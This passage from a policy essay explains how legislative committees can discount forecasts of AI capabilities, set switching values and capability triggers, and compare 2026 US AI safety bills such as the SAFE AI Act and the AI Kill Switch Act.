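| Hinton, 2016: AI outperforms radiologists | 5 years | More than 10 years | Above 2 |
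| Human Rights Watch, 2012: autonomous weapons | 20 to 30 years | About 8 years | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Experts surveyed on the virology test | More than 5 years | Months | About 0.1 or less |

These cases are well known, so they don't show the typical ratio. But no single multiplier would have corrected them all, and one that corrected Musk's date would have made the virology forecast several times worse. Todd's rule of thumb for company leaders corresponds to a ratio between 1 and 3, but applying it to a panel of biologists would be a mistake.

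Hinton's forecast has no final ratio yet because machines haven't reached the threshold. If a committee left all such forecasts out of its record, it would drop many of the most overoptimistic ones and overestimate the forecasters' accuracy.

When a record is short or mixed, widening the range is safer than moving the date. Suppose the committee keeps three years as the median but raises the standard deviation from 0.7 to 1.0. The 80% range then runs from about 10 months to 11 years, and the chance that the robot arrives within the first year is 14%. The later date with the narrower range has about the same late end, but it puts that chance at less than 2%, and a committee that believed it might see no reason to prepare.

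Widening the range around the forecast date still leaves a 50% chance of arrival within three years, which is too high if these forecasters tend to predict dates that are too early. A committee that knows of this tendency from a long record of similar claims should also move the date later.

### When the discount changes the vote

Finally, the committee has to compare the probability with what is at stake. Suppose a law that licenses sellers of lock-picking robots would cost £1 million. Without it, burglars will do £20 million of damage if the robot arrives within three years, and the law would prevent half of that. The law's expected saving is therefore £10 million multiplied by the probability that the robot arrives in that time, so it is worth passing if that probability is above 10%.

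The law is worth passing at any probability above 10%, so it is worth passing at both 27% and 60%. The committee's vote therefore doesn't depend on whether the advocate is as reliable as the disinterested expert. The uncertainty about the advocate's false alarms wouldn't change the vote either, since 21% and 43% are also above 10%.

The advocate's warning didn't change the vote either, because the committee already estimated 20% and would have passed the law anyway. The vote would have changed only if the advocate had said the robot was more than three years away, which would have lowered the estimate to 6%.

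The Treasury calls the 10% a switching value, the point at which a proposal stops being worth the money, and tells officials to calculate one for at least their preferred option. This is a good habit for legislators because judging whether a probability is above 10% is often much easier than estimating the probability itself.

The discount matters more when the committee can choose between a mild law and a strict one. Suppose a complete ban on the robots would cost £4 million and prevent 90% of the damage.

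| Chance that the robot arrives | Net benefit of licensing | Net benefit of a ban | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | −£0.4 million | −£2.9 million | No law |
| 27% | £1.7 million | £0.9 million | Licensing |
| 60% | £5.0 million | £6.8 million | Ban |

The ban becomes better than licensing at 37.5%. A committee that gave the advocate's word as much weight as the expert's would therefore be right to pass a law but would choose the wrong one.

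The example also assumes that a working robot is certain to cause £20 million of damage. If the chance of that much damage is only one in five, the expected loss from a working robot is £4 million, and licensing is worth its cost only if the chance of a working robot is above 50%. A committee would then vote for licensing at 60% but not at 27%. Advocates have forecast harms less accurately than capabilities, so the committee may gain more by questioning whether a working robot would lead to burglaries than by questioning the forecast date.

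Very large losses cause the opposite problem. If the loss were £20 billion, licensing would be worth its cost at any probability above 0.01%, and no witness could plausibly bring the estimate down that far, so the forecast would no longer affect the decision. Legislators should then ask whether the law would reduce the danger, because with so much at stake, even a tiny chance that it made things worse could matter more than its cost.

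### What to ask a witness

A committee can get most of the numbers it needs by asking a few questions. It should send them in writing so that nobody can drop the hedges from the answers.

- What is the probability that machines reach this threshold by your date, and what are the earliest and latest dates you would take seriously?
- What would we observe if they had reached it, and who could check?
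- How likely is the harm if we pass this law, and how likely is it if we don't?
- What have you forecast before, including forecasts that haven't come due, and what happened?
- Where did your date come from, and which other witnesses rely on the same source?
- What result in the next year would make you move the date later, and what would make you move it earlier?
- Which part of the danger is further away than most people on your side believe?

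The third question follows Boeken and colleagues' advice to ask for a forecast under each policy. Amodei similarly argues that the chance of an AI disaster depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it, so it shouldn't be treated as fixed. A low estimate from someone who expects strict laws is therefore not a reason to reject those laws.

A witness who can't name any result that would change their predicted date isn't really making a forecast. They may be making a moral argument, such as that machines should never decide to kill people, and the committee should weigh that separately.

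The last question lets the witness say something against their own interest, since most advocates probably know of at least one popular fear they consider exaggerated.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Some critics would reject the calculation entirely. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't rely on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but nothing like extinction by AI has happened before. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this leaves only guesswork. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle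 half of the AI experts gave estimates ranging from 0.25% to 12%.

A good record is only weak evidence that a forecaster doesn't exaggerate rare dangers, because scoring rules barely penalize doing so. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. That forecaster will give 1% to events whose true probability is one in a million. Each time such an event fails to happen, their Brier score for that forecast is only 0.0001 worse than the other forecaster's. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to show reliably which of the two was better.

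They also argue that, to act legitimately, a government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation they could reasonably accept, and that an expert's guess of 10% doesn't meet that standard.

These objections are strong against putting an extinction estimate into the committee's calculation, but much weaker against forecasts of when a machine will pass a stated test. Narayanan and Kapoor accept such forecasts, and agree that a good record on some AI milestones is evidence of skill at forecasting others. They caution that a test may have little to do with real work. They agreed with a 96% forecast on Metaculus that machines would match people by 2040, but only because the question defined matching people as passing certain exams.

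Narayanan and Kapoor's own recommendation also depends on a forecast. They say governments should reject restrictions on AI development, partly because restrictions would probably increase the risk. A reader replied beneath the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer part of this objection in a footnote, where they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit people's freedom. That is a defensible political principle, but it doesn't reduce the danger.

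They do offer a practical test, which is to prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible. The reader's reply suggests a second test, that the policies should also help if the risk is high. If a policy passes both, the decision to adopt it depends very little on a forecast.

### Does asking for evidence cause delay?

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell accept that governments need evidence, but argue that a high standard of proof favours doing nothing, because AI companies hold much of the evidence and have little reason to release it. They compare recent calls for more evidence about AI with the testimony of a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

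The comparison with tobacco is a fair warning that industry can misuse a demand for proof, but it is weaker evidence about AI itself, because sometimes proof really is missing. By 1965, large studies had already linked smoking to lung cancer, whereas the worst predicted harms from AI haven't happened.

Casper and colleagues also discount the other side's experts. They found that five of the seventeen people who signed a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy, including a vice president at Meta, had company ties that the article didn't list. A committee that discounts advocates of regulation for their interests should discount these people too.

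Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is to distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they say it is a reason to pass process rules quickly, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process rules, including a register of the most powerful models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

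This works because a register can have a low switching value. It might prevent only a little harm directly, but it costs so little that it can be worth having even if the probability of a serious harm is only 1% or 2%. Almost everyone in the dispute would accept that at least one serious harm is that likely, even if they disagree about extinction.

Companies object mainly to the burden and to the possibility that the information could lead to stricter laws later. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to do the most expensive items on the list. They accept that stricter laws could follow, but say this would happen only if the evidence persuaded legislators, which is the purpose of collecting it.

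A harder problem is that a company can comply with process rules without revealing much, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's public report showed. The rules help only if someone outside the company can see the important parts.

### The case for precaution

A third view is that legislators should act on a serious danger without waiting for a reliable probability. The strong form of the precautionary principle requires anyone who wants to do something that might be ruinous to show first that it is safe. The Future Society came close to this when it proposed that developers show their models to be "absolutely trustworthy".

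Precaution makes most sense when the loss would be permanent and the protection is cheap, which is why people buy fire insurance. A committee might reasonably spend £1 million to remove a 6% chance of a disaster that a town could never recover from, even if the average loss looked too small to justify the spending.

But keeping a technology out of use can also do harm. If regulators had kept Waymo's cars off the road until somebody proved them safe, human drivers covering the same distance would probably have seriously hurt more people than the cars did. A precautionary rule needs a test for when the danger has passed, or it will keep people from using a machine that is safer than what they use now.

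### Rules that wait for a test

Legislators can avoid much of the argument about dates by writing a capability trigger, a rule that takes effect when a machine reaches a measured level of performance. For example, they could require sellers to get a licence once any robot opens five common front-door locks in a government laboratory. The rule would start whenever a robot passed that test, and would cost almost nothing if none ever did.

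Rules triggered by measured performance work particularly well when the argument for regulation is that AI isn't capable enough yet. A law that allowed each company's driverless cars on the road only after they passed the tests Cummings wanted would have kept the early ones off and admitted better ones later, without anyone having to predict the year they would be ready. This approach can't yet work for autonomous weapons, because no army publishes the error rates such a rule would need.

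For the too-capable argument, a trigger still requires some forecasting. Safeguards take time to install, so the trigger has to go off before a model is dangerous. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it scores 80 on some test, scores rise by 20 points a year, and safeguards take six months. The trigger has to be at 70 or below. If progress doubles to 40 points a year, it has to be at 60 or below. Legislators still need to predict how fast scores will rise over the next six months, but that is much easier than predicting when a model will reach 80.

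The test also has to measure the ability that matters. Models passed a demanding virology test around the time that novices using them were still failing at laboratory work, so a trigger based on the test could have gone off years early. Whoever controls the threshold can also change it, as Anthropic did with its higher threshold for biological weapons in 2026.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a testing requirement is only as strong as the agency that runs the tests. In the United States that agency is CAISI, the federal centre that evaluates AI models, and it would need enough staff and equipment to keep up with every major release. The institute suggests that government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five leading laboratories.

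Until governments have that capacity, some laws use the computing power that went into a model as a proxy for its abilities. Computing power is easy to measure in advance, but it is a rough guide to danger and becomes less accurate as developers learn to get more ability from less of it. Leicht, in *Powerless Predictions*, lists this growing imprecision among the causes of the veto of California's SB 1047 in 2024. Casper and colleagues defend computing-power thresholds for process rules, where the worst result of a mistake is that the developer of a harmless model has to fill in some forms. They think a ban on deploying a model would need a more careful analysis.

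Measured capabilities seem to persuade legislators more than forecasts do. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that American officials who had dismissed national security warnings for months began to change their position after Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unprecedented hacking abilities in April 2026. Leicht argued in 2025 that forecasts had very little effect on policy, and that advocates had damaged their credibility by exaggerating near-term harms.

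Leicht still thinks forecasts are useful for preparing legislation. Chances to pass a law arise suddenly and are brief, so a campaign that correctly predicts what will cause the next one can have a bill ready. On this view, an advocate's forecast may be more useful to the advocate's own organisation than to a committee.

### What the 2026 bills assume about the future

American legislators proposed nearly every kind of rule in 2026, and the proposals differ greatly in how much they depend on a forecast.

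| Measure | Example | What legislators have to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | State laws | Almost nothing |
| Report incidents | State laws, SAFE AI Act | Almost nothing |
| Keep the ability to shut a model down | AI Kill Switch Act | That somebody may need to use it |
| Test models before release | SAFE AI Act, MONITOR Act | That the tests will catch the danger |
| Block a dangerous model | SAFE AI Act, Anthropic's draft | How much harm an existing model would do |
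| Limit how fast capabilities grow | SAFE AI Act | How fast they will grow and where the danger starts |
| Override state laws for three years | Great American AI Act | That states won't need their own rules in that time |

State laws mostly use the measures at the top. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus, in the states and abroad, that developers should write and publish safety plans. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California's allows them 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A legislator can support all of these measures whether they expect human-level AI next year or in 2060.

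The case for the AI Kill Switch Act depends almost as little on an accurate forecast. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the ability to slow them, suspend them or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). That ability is worth having even without a prediction of when it will be needed.

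*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main federal bills. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. All three would let the government block a dangerous model. That decision would rest mainly on tests of a model that already exists, so legislators don't need to know when a dangerous model will arrive.

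Officials would still need to estimate harm. The SAFE AI Act would give them emergency powers over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A draft bill that Anthropic circulated would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

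Exact figures make a rule look easier to apply than it is. A model with a 5% chance of causing $40 billion of damage has an expected damage of $2 billion, but will probably cause no damage. Officials would have to show a danger of that size before the model had hurt anyone, which requires predicting harm from capability, the step experts have found hardest. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

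One part of the SAFE AI Act depends heavily on forecasts. It would let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or how much computing power and other inputs they use. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines such "pacing" as controlling when developers build AI above a specified level of capability. To set a sensible limit, officials have to judge what level is dangerous and how soon companies would otherwise reach it. A discount on an advocate's date could matter most here, because a limit that is too strict delays useful medicines and software.

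Measures that restrain regulators can depend on forecasts too. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft Great American AI Act would override state laws on AI model development for three years. Legislators who vote for this clause are assuming that the federal rules will be enough until it expires. If they think there is a 27% chance of a dangerous capability in that time, they should want strong federal rules in return. The draft would also make companies disclose mass layoffs related to AI, which would help show whether forecasts like Amodei's about office jobs were right.

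Forecast dates matter most for deciding when a law should take effect. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the Act's biggest problem. If Congress passed the Act in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028. In April 2026, Kokotajlo forecast fully automated programming at about that time.

If a witness says "three years", the estimated chance that machines reach the threshold before the law starts depends heavily on how the committee corrects the date. It is about 6% if the committee moves the median to 4.5 years and keeps the narrower range, and about 24% if it keeps the three-year median and widens the range. The bill partly allows for this risk by giving the commerce secretary emergency powers almost at once. Congress could go further and start the remaining measures after 18 months or when a model first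 passes a named test, whichever comes sooner.
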